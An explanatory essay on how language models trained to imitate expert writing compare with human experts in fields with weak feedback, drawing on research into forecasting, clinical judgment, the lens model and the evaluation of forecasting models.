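# How language models trained on human text compare with human experts where feedback is weak

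## What makes a judgment domain wicked, and what is an imitation-trained model?

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people have written. That text includes a great deal of expert judgment, such as physicians' case reports, analysts' forecasts, accounts of negotiations and advice about how to deal with other people. Weather forecasters and chess players find out quickly whether they were right. But geopolitical analysts, physicians who estimate how long a patient will live, negotiators and people who try to read a stranger's intentions often find out late or never, and the feedback they do get can mislead them.

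A model trained on the writing of experts who get weak feedback might learn good judgment, or it might learn only to sound like an expert. It might also do well on some questions and badly on similar-looking ones. To tell which has happened, we need to know how weak feedback affects human experts and what kinds of feedback a language model receives.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgment it bears on. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell his main example, a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for recognising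 typhoid in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and his diagnoses were invariably right. But he was also carrying the infection from patient to patient on his hands. Each new case seemed to confirm his method, so more experience could only have made him more confident in it.

The 2015 paper makes the idea more exact by separating the learning setting, where a person gathers experience, from the target setting, where the person applies it. The environment is kind when the two match, but they can differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who picks applicants by a test score may see only the work of people who passed, which leaves her with no evidence about the people she turned away. If the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, their good work will make the test look like a better predictor than it is. If the local university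 has since lowered its standards, her experience comes from a different kind of applicant than the ones she now has to judge.

Hogarth and his co-authors call an environment kind when the two settings differ only by chance, even though heavy noise can make prediction harder there than in some wicked environments. More observations help against noise but may do nothing against a systematic mismatch, which matters for language models because they learn from more text than any person could read.

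Most writers now use "wicked domain" more loosely, for any field where feedback on judgments is missing, late, noisy or misleading. This usage can hide a point that Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on business expertise, draws from Hogarth's book. Wickedness is a property of the conditions under which a person learns, and someone can change those conditions without changing the field. In Hogarth's example, emergency-room physicians rarely see what happens to their patients, who go home or move to another ward. But diseases still have regular signs, so a hospital could make the emergency room a kinder place to learn by telling physicians what happened to their patients.

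Daniel Kahneman made his name documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein made his studying the successes of fire commanders and nurses. They set out to map their disagreements and found few. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next.
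- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved the price.

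Confidence does not make up for the absence of either condition. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are often expert at some of their tasks but not others. An auditor who is reliable on accounts receivable may be much less reliable at spotting signs of fraud. A finding that physicians or language models are "good at medicine" should therefore specify the task.

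### How experts fare when feedback is weak

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success, repeat offending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

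*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's tally, the formulas won in 63 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and 65 showed no difference. These figures support the claim that experts seldom beat formulas, but the popular summary that algorithms beat experts is too strong, because nearly half the studies were ties.

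Kahneman and Klein attribute this to weak cues and do not take it as proof of incompetence. In their view, a formula can detect a weak cue and apply it the same way every time, while a human judge who sees the same case twice often reaches two different conclusions. Even a formula fitted to a clinician's own past judgments tends to beat the clinician. Kahneman and Klein add that building a formula requires a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases. A formula fitted to recorded outcomes has a large advantage because it has had feedback that a busy clinician mostly goes without.

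The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts by collecting about 28,000 predictions over many years from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, then comparing them with what happened. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that forecasts more of the same, while formal statistical models outperformed everyone.

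Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big idea everywhere and often said "certain" and "impossible". Foxes drew on many sources, often said "maybe" and "however", and had modest predictive skill. The two groups did not differ in ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. A later experiment suggests that this is less true over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament in which five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that most of the questions concerned events more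 than a month and less than a year away, and that the organisers chose questions where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

### Keeping score

The tournament used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25.

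Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 70% each time gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is perfect. A colleague who said 90% each time was on the right side of 50% just as often, but his overconfidence raises his score to (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if he had said 50% each time. A third forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the other three scores 0.019, because she could tell the cases apart, which calibration alone does not require.

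If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when q equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, and no forecaster can remove it. A Brier score of 0.15 may therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, and a comparison between people and models means little unless both answered the same questions at the same time.

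The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events over two years. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams. About 70% of them kept that status the following year, far more than would be expected by chance.

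Kokotajlo reports scores on an older scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are halved to match the definition above. In the second year, a forecaster who gave every possible answer equal odds would have scored about 0.27, and the best individual scored 0.07. Someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time would score about 0.065. Superforecasters forecasting 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary participants forecasting 100 days ahead.

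Selection and teamwork each explain part of this. Practice and teaching also seem to matter. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and they were more accurate than untrained volunteers in all four years. The tournament also made the learning environment kinder, although world politics was as unpredictable as ever. Forecasters gave dated, numerical forecasts that were later scored, which political analysts ordinarily don't do.

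Other fields fall short of that in different ways. The gradings below are rough, and those for games, negotiation and social judgment are based on general knowledge of those activities, not on measurement.

| Field | Delay before the outcome | Noise | Availability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range weather (for comparison) | Hours to days | Moderate | Full, after every forecast |
| Strategic games such as Diplomacy | Hours to days | Moderate | Result clear, but not which move decided it |
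| Medical diagnosis | Days to months | Moderate | Often reaches someone other than the first physician |
| Geopolitical forecasting | Weeks to years | High | Public, though few forecasters keep score |
| Medical prognosis | Months to years | High, and treatment changes the result | Good for deaths, patchy for the rest |
| Negotiation | None for the deal itself | High | The other side's limit usually stays hidden |
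| Social judgment | Often indefinite | High | People seldom reveal what they thought |

In social judgment, people also avoid whatever went badly the first time, so they never collect the evidence that would correct them. Hogarth and his co-authors discuss this as the hot stove effect. For example, someone who dislikes a new colleague and avoids him will probably go on disliking him.

### What a language model learns from

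Training begins with a stage called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 20% gives a penalty of 1.61 and 80% gives 0.22. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This trains the model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it was correct. If a physician wrote down a mistaken prognosis, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that mistake.

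The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People or other models write examples of good answers, and the model learns to predict those in the same way. The examples are fewer and better chosen, but both stages are imitation training, in which a model learns to reproduce what people wrote or did and gets no feedback on whether they were right. An imitation-trained model in the strict sense has had no other kind of training.

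Training on human ratings changes what a language model learns from. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns through trial and reward, called reinforcement learning, to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This works well where a rater can recognise a good answer. But a rater who compares two forecasts of an election next year cannot know which is right, and has to judge them by how well each is argued. In a wicked domain, ratings may therefore teach a model to please experts without making it more accurate.

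Outcome training rewards a model according to how events turned out. For a forecasting model, the reward could be the Brier score on questions that have since resolved. Developers use a related method on mathematics and software, where a program can check an answer within seconds. Those fields are among the kindest learning environments, and skill learned there may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers.

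The leading models of 2026 were trained with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, which takes them well past pure imitation. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including synthetic text and the preference data used during reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model, and mentions grading during reinforcement learning in its safety documentation. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is ordinary practice across the industry. But reinforcement learning can reward a rater's approval, a passed software test or a forecast that came true, so its use alone is no evidence that a model has learned from events in the world.

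Developers also run many models inside a scaffold, a program that makes the model search the web, split up a question, or answer several times and combine the results. A scaffold can improve answers considerably without further training, so a high score for the whole system may have little to do with what the model learned from human text.

### Whether text can stand in for feedback

In Hogarth's terms, a language model's learning setting is mostly text, and its target setting is a patient, an election or a negotiation. The two probably differ in systematic ways that more text of the same kind would not correct. Journalists write more about successful companies than failed ones. Forecasts get prominent coverage and then, as Gardner and Tetlock complain, everybody forgets them. If the typhoid physician had published his notes, they would have read as a run of correct diagnoses.

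But text also records what happened. Newspapers print a forecast in December and report the event in June, and medical journals report who survived. No single analyst compares decades of other people's predictions with the results, but a model trained on the whole archive has at least been exposed to both. Next-token prediction does not require the model to connect them, though it may do so where that helps it predict the text. Experiments are needed to determine how far this happens.

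If human writing contains enough evidence about reality, a model trained on it could offer sound judgment in the fields where people have had the least chance to develop it. Otherwise, the model will repeat experts' errors with the same confidence, and its users will struggle to notice because they also lack feedback.

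## Can a model that imitates experts become better than they are?

A model trained to predict what experts write can do better than the experts. Experts apply their own methods inconsistently, and a model can learn a method while losing some of the inconsistency. A model trained on many writers can also pool their opinions and combine facts that no single writer knew. Researchers have measured gains of both kinds. How much these gains help where feedback is weak depends largely on whether experts make the same mistakes.

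### A formula that copies one judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, considered a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone calls how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. Goldberg proposed fitting one to the psychologist's judgments instead. A regression finds the weights on the cues recorded for each caller, such as the number of past attempts, that best reproduce the psychologist's ratings. The formula then rates new callers in the psychologist's place.

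Such a formula can be more accurate than the person it copies. An equation from psychology called the lens model shows when this happens, by splitting a judge's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation:

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
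- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judgments.
- G is the agreement between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcomes would require.
- C is the accuracy left over after both sums, for example from noticing that two cues matter only in combination.

The formula that copies the judge is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1, the equation's second term is zero, and its accuracy is G·Rₑ. Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The judge would be more accurate than the formula only if C were above about 0.29, meaning that the judge noticed a good deal about the cases that a weighted sum can't capture.

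Goldberg tested whether formulas that imitate experts can be more accurate than the experts themselves. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had decided, from scores on a personality questionnaire, whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. The formulas were more accurate than 86% of the psychologists they imitated. When he built them on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But average accuracy, measured as the correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses, rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. On Goldberg's average figures, inconsistency lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, but valid judgments that the formulas missed raised it by more than half that amount.

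A copy's consistency may matter more than the weights it takes from the expert. Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports results for formulas that counted each cue in the right direction but gave it a random weight. On Goldberg's patients, these formulas had an average correlation of 0.30 with the actual diagnoses, almost the same as the copies. Equal weights scored 0.34, and a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses scored 0.46 on new cases. When students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, the judges averaged 0.33, their copies 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. The experts were useful for knowing which cues mattered and in which direction.

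Dawes also describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which physicians examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the recorded features did. Expert writing may likewise contain good evidence even where its conclusions are worthless. However, Einhorn needed the survival times to fit the formula, and a model that only imitated the physicians' ratings would have been as inaccurate as they were.

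Removing noise should therefore help in a wicked domain, but only in proportion to what the experts have learned. If weak feedback has left G at 0.3 and the other figures stay as above, the judge scores 0.168 and the copy scores 0.21. The copy is again 25% better than the judge, but its judgments are still poor.

### Pooling many judges

Goldberg also averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists. The average scored 0.35, better than both the typical psychologist and the typical formula. Fitting a formula to the average brought no further gain, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

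Voting works the same way. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). A majority of 25 such judges is right about 85% of the time.

A language model can produce something like this vote in a single answer. If 60% of the experts in its training text would recommend treatment A and 40% treatment B, a well-trained model gives A a probability of 60%. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks from those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks A 60% of the time, so it is no more reliable than an expert chosen at random. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answer. At 0.5 the program picks A 69% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

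*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proved that a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best expert it imitates, in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

In one experiment, small models were trained to predict the written records of online chess games one character at a time. The models never saw a board or the rules, and they were not rewarded for winning. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500. The third did not surpass the players it learned from.

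Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, where a low temperature steered the model away from serious blunders. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes them. They found that moves varied less in the stronger groups' games, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. They claim only that the models removed errors, and they report no sign that the models found ideas beyond those of the players they imitated. On average, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 had less than an even chance against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest tested setting.

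*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, made the role of scattered errors clearer. The researchers generated text by simulated experts about fictional people and places, then trained models on it. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could do this because the experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer was still the most common.

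A yes-or-no forecast has only one wrong answer, so experts' errors cannot scatter across many different answers. If most experts expect a war that does not come, a model sampled at a low temperature will repeat their mistake more reliably. Pooling should therefore help when analysts err for different reasons and do harm when one mistaken view dominates their writing.

Low temperature is also only a loose description of the leading models of 2026. Like low temperature, reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, but these are the answers that earned a reward, which may not be the ones most experts would give.

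### Combining what no single expert holds

Abreu and colleagues describe another way a model can outperform everyone it learned from, in fields where most people share a misconception and a specialist knows better. The model follows whichever person knows the subject at hand. It doesn't need to be told who that is, provided that people write more about what they know well than about what they get wrong. In the simulated world, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

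That condition seems plausible in medicine, where cardiologists write much of the literature on the heart, but less so in political commentary. If editors prefer commentators who sound certain, Tetlock's hedgehogs will write more of the text than his more accurate foxes, and a model trained on that text will lean towards the hedgehogs' views.

The task is harder when the answer appears nowhere in the training text and the model has to combine facts to reach it. For example, one expert may know that a president is gravely ill, and another may know who takes over under the constitution. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required combining two facts from different experts' areas. A model with a billion parameters had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Accuracy rose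 above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering.

Combining facts in this way could be valuable in geopolitics and medicine, where specialists seldom read one another's work. Current models write out long chains of reasoning and are probably better at combining facts than the model in this experiment. But developers strengthen that reasoning with reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to imitation alone. Abreu and colleagues also do not address the discovery of skills that none of the teachers had even in part.

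### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that human text does not limit a model to human ability. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts them from the number has to factor it, which is far harder. Likewise, a journalist can wait for an election result before reporting it, but a model that predicts the result from the preceding text has to forecast the election.

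Someone who knows a colleague well enough to predict his mistakes can also do so without making the same mistakes himself. Training therefore keeps rewarding a model for improving after it reaches the level of the people who wrote the text.

This argument against a fixed ceiling is sound, but it does not establish how far any real model gets. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared predicting human text to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player first sees the opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player who wins a third of the games, as random play would, has not shown the ability to do so, however hard the task is in principle.

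Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, added that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that produced it. If physicians habitually overestimate how long their patients will live, a model may learn to predict their estimates by overestimating in the same way. But a model can't predict random errors with any practical amount of knowledge.

The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports Yudkowsky with the related point that people also predict what they will sense next. The comparison is only partly fair, because a person can sense the outcome directly, while a language model gets it only if somebody wrote it down.

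Christiano also suggested a way to find out where a model's ability comes from. The model is asked to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and also to predict how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the simulated reasoning does better, the model has copied useful human methods. If the direct prediction does better, the model has probably picked up regularities that people have not put into words. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects.

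Even a model that has learned such regularities may not use them. If a request reads like a physician's case note, the model may write the prognosis a physician would write, including the mistakes. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that writers often put the outcome first. If chess records began with the winner's name, a user could ask for a game that White wins and might get better moves for White. Using this method for forecasting requires forecasts labelled as right or wrong, and few political forecasts have such labels.

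If this argument is right, a model should have hidden ability in wicked domains where its training text records outcomes, such as elections, wars and deaths. It should have much less in social judgment, because people seldom write down what they really think of one another.

### Shared errors and unwritten knowledge

Pooling experts' judgments cannot remove a mistake that all the experts make. Suppose a misleading cue fools every expert in a fifth of cases, and in the remaining cases each expert is independently right 75% of the time. Each expert is then right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75). A majority of three is right 67.5% of the time and a majority of 25 just under 80%, but no panel, however large, can do better than 80%. The experts also agree unanimously in the misleading cases, so a user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will be most confident in cases where the panel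 is always wrong.

Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a formula that simulates the judges will reproduce those misconceptions. Misleading feedback makes shared misconceptions likely, because people who learn from the same distorted record tend to draw the same wrong lesson. For example, polling a hundred of Hogarth's emergency physicians would not reveal outcomes that none of them saw.

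A separate difficulty is that experts don't write down everything they know. Klein's neonatal nurses, for instance, might record their alarm and the later blood test but not the look of the infant that caused the alarm. In the lens model's terms, a cue is missing, and even perfect weights on the remaining cues cannot recover it. Negotiators have an incentive not to explain themselves, because revealing their true limits weakens their position. A model trained on text will therefore probably do worse, relative to experts, where their skill depends on tone of voice, physical appearance or private information.

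### Does human data set a ceiling?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make the broadest case that imitation has a limit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can make a model competent at many tasks, but doubt that it can make a model much better than people. New theorems and scientific discoveries lie outside existing human knowledge, so no collection of human text contains them. A model trained on the thinking of an earlier century would also learn that century's errors in physics, and only tests against the world could correct them.

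Silver and Sutton apply the same objection to human ratings, because raters cannot reward a strategy they underestimate. They propose that models should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated roughly 100 million more while a program checked its work.

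This argument needs refining, because the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 became better than those players without learning from games of their own. The ability of the best individual in the data is therefore not the limit. But Silver and Sutton could reply that 1500 is a modest rating, and that programs that learned from their own games have become far better than the best human players. Combining many people's knowledge seems to raise the limit on what a model can learn by imitation, but not to remove it.

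Another reply is that human text records outcomes as well as opinions, so a model can learn something from other people's experience. Silver and Sutton are right that this experience is second-hand and that the model cannot run an experiment nobody has thought of. But the first aim in forecasting or prognosis is to match the best available judgment, and the written record may be enough for that.

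Their remedy is also hardest to apply where experts most need help. AlphaProof could check a proof quickly and try again. A model that forecasts wars has to wait months or years for the outcome, and it cannot replay a crisis with a different policy. Developers can train on questions that have already resolved, as some do for forecasting, or add planning in a simulated game, as Meta did with its Diplomacy player Cicero. Real negotiations and friendships have neither many scored cases nor a reliable simulator. In those fields, developers may have to rely on human text for some time, along with any mistakes its authors shared.

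## How can judgment be told apart from fluent imitation?

A sound prognosis and a convincing imitation of one can read exactly alike. A model with transferable judgment is accurate about outcomes, stays accurate when the wording, type of case or question format changes, and does not need to see other people's opinions first. Fluent imitation resembles expert reasoning and pleases expert readers without matching accuracy about the world. Six questions help to tell them apart:

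1. Does the answer key record what happened, or what experts agreed on?
2. Does the model add anything to the opinions it can see?
3. Does its accuracy survive changes to a question's wording or structure?
4. Does its accuracy carry over to formats where people have written little or had little feedback?
5. Are its probabilities calibrated, and do they fit together?
6. How accurate is it without outcome training, planning or search?

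### When style improves and accuracy does not

In early 2023 several groups trained small, freely available models on answers from ChatGPT and claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built similar models to see what such models learn. They trained them mostly on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

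After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 17% to 10% correct on questions about facts in Wikipedia, and a model with 13 billion fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Meanwhile, the share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One answer about a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. The crowd workers were not specialists and could easily miss such errors. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends.

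The study does not show that imitation teaches only style. Accuracy rose to 22% and 27% when the researchers trained the models on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 questions like those in the test. Pre-training is also imitation training. It had given the models the facts they already knew, and it used far more text than the general conversations contained.

Later work on reasoning found more mixed results. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. R1 tended to write more about problems that took people longer to solve, with a correlation of 0.64. In the six models, this correlation fell from 0.53 before the imitation training to 0.34 after it, but average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. Most of that gain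 came from syllogisms and problems about relations between objects, while accuracy on common-sense judgments about causes rose by only 2.3 percentage points.

Training text can also change how careful a model looks. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training on reasoning that rarely backtracked, and only 0.27 times afterward. How often a model visibly reconsiders is therefore weak evidence of how good its judgment is.

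### What the answer key measures

Scoring models against a consensus key, an answer key made from what experts agree on, can rank a model that imitates experts above a more accurate one. Suppose the key consists of a panel of physicians' opinions on yes-or-no cases, and the panel is right 70% of the time. A model that reproduces those opinions scores 100% but is right in only 70% of cases. Another model is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. It scores only 62%, because that is how often it agrees with the panel (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

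Scoring judgments against actual outcomes avoids relying on agreement with other people's judgments, but it takes many cases. If a physician gives a patient a 20% chance of dying and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been sound. In social judgment, agreement is sometimes the right measure. For example, whether most people would find a remark rude depends on what most people think.

### Comparing a forecast with the opinion supplied

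Many tests show the model an expert opinion or a market price along with the question. The copier baseline is the score a model would earn by repeating that opinion or price. Dominus (2026) points out in a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, that the idea applies well beyond forecasting. For example, a medical test that includes the treatment guideline in the prompt should report the score a model would earn by simply following the guideline.

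Beating the baseline is only part of the test, as an invented example shows. A market gives each of ten events a 60% chance, and six of them happen. Three forecasters answer the same questions:

- The copier says 60% every time.
- The noisy copier says 70% for half of the events that happen and half of those that do not, and 50% for the rest.
- The third forecaster has information of her own but is overconfident. She says 90% for four of the events that happen and one that does not, and 10% for the rest.

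The last column averages each forecast with the market's 60% before scoring it.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Difference from the market | Brier score after averaging with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Noisy copier | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.2425 |
| Own information | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.2025 |

The copier has the best Brier score, and the other two forecasters tie. Subtracting the market's score does not change this order, because it lowers every score by the same 0.24. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, proves that subtracting the market's score never changes the order when all forecasters answer the same questions. Averaging each forecaster's predictions with the market's does separate them, because only the third forecaster's average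 improves on the market, even though she fails to beat it on her own.

Researchers have begun to run this test on real models, with mixed results. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a mixture that gave the market 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that a mixture beat the market price on "mention markets", where people bet on whether a speaker will use certain words.

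A model can improve on a market's prices without judging individual cases well. If the prices are always too low, a forecaster who knows nothing about the cases can improve on them by always saying 100%. A model that only matches the market is also hard to interpret, because it may have copied the price or reached the same number by sound reasoning of its own. Hiding the price helps to distinguish these two explanations, which is why *Do Your Own Research* (2026) hides it. When models could see the price, all of them converged on it without reliably beating it.

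But the price may still appear in the model's training text or in web search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether AI would win a medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons online since May 2023.

### Changing the question

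Someone who understands a case should give the same answer when its wording changes and a different answer when the relevant facts change. A tester can reorder the options, rename the countries in a crisis or rewrite a case note in a patient's own words. The tester can also change one detail in a medical case so that the textbook diagnosis no longer fits. A model that still gives that diagnosis is probably matching the case to a familiar pattern.

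Odd wording also confuses people, so experts should answer the altered questions too. A model that gives the same answer to every version may still be wrong.

A harder version of this test uses a format that people seldom write about. The tester might ask for the full range of likely turnouts in a small town instead of the winner of a national election, or invent a game whose strategy nobody has discussed. Existing benchmarks cover such tasks unevenly. Paleka and colleagues found that questions from prediction markets lean towards American politics, sport and economics. In ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, about half of the 6,402 questions they counted came from a single database of armed conflicts.

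A model may be less accurate on unfamiliar questions only because they are harder for everyone. If its accuracy drops much more than that of experts, this suggests imitation. But outsiders can rarely check what the model's training text contained, so they can rarely be sure which questions are unfamiliar to it.

### Probabilities that fit together

Some errors in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known, which is especially useful where feedback is weak. For example, a model should not give a war a 20% chance of starting by June and a 15% chance of starting by December of the same year. Its probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will fail should add up to 100%. However, these checks only catch contradictions, and a forecaster who misunderstands a conflict can still give consistent probabilities.

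Measuring calibration requires known outcomes, and the result can mislead about how much a forecaster knows. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. She is less well calibrated, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true, but she knows far more about the election. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

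### Taking the system apart

A complete system may perform well for reasons that have little to do with imitating human text. Researchers can test this by removing the search tool, the planning program or the training on outcomes and asking the same questions again. ForecastBench separates some of these parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two leaderboards, one for models as their developers supply them, without tools or further training, and one that allows any enhancement.

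Even the plain models on the first leaderboard have usually had some reinforcement learning. A fair test of imitation would need the version from before that stage, which outsiders can seldom get. That version may also follow instructions badly, so its score may understate what it knows. Researchers also cannot isolate judgment by subtracting one score from another, because the parts depend on each other. Search, for example, helps a model more if it already knows what to look for.

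### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the answer reaches a model through its training data or search results. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example from economics. A model reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank and predicts that inflation will rise. It may have inferred this from the statement or learned it from articles written in 2022.

Telling a model to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date is only a partial remedy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, the date when its training text is supposed to end, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. It closed 91% of the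 gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily.

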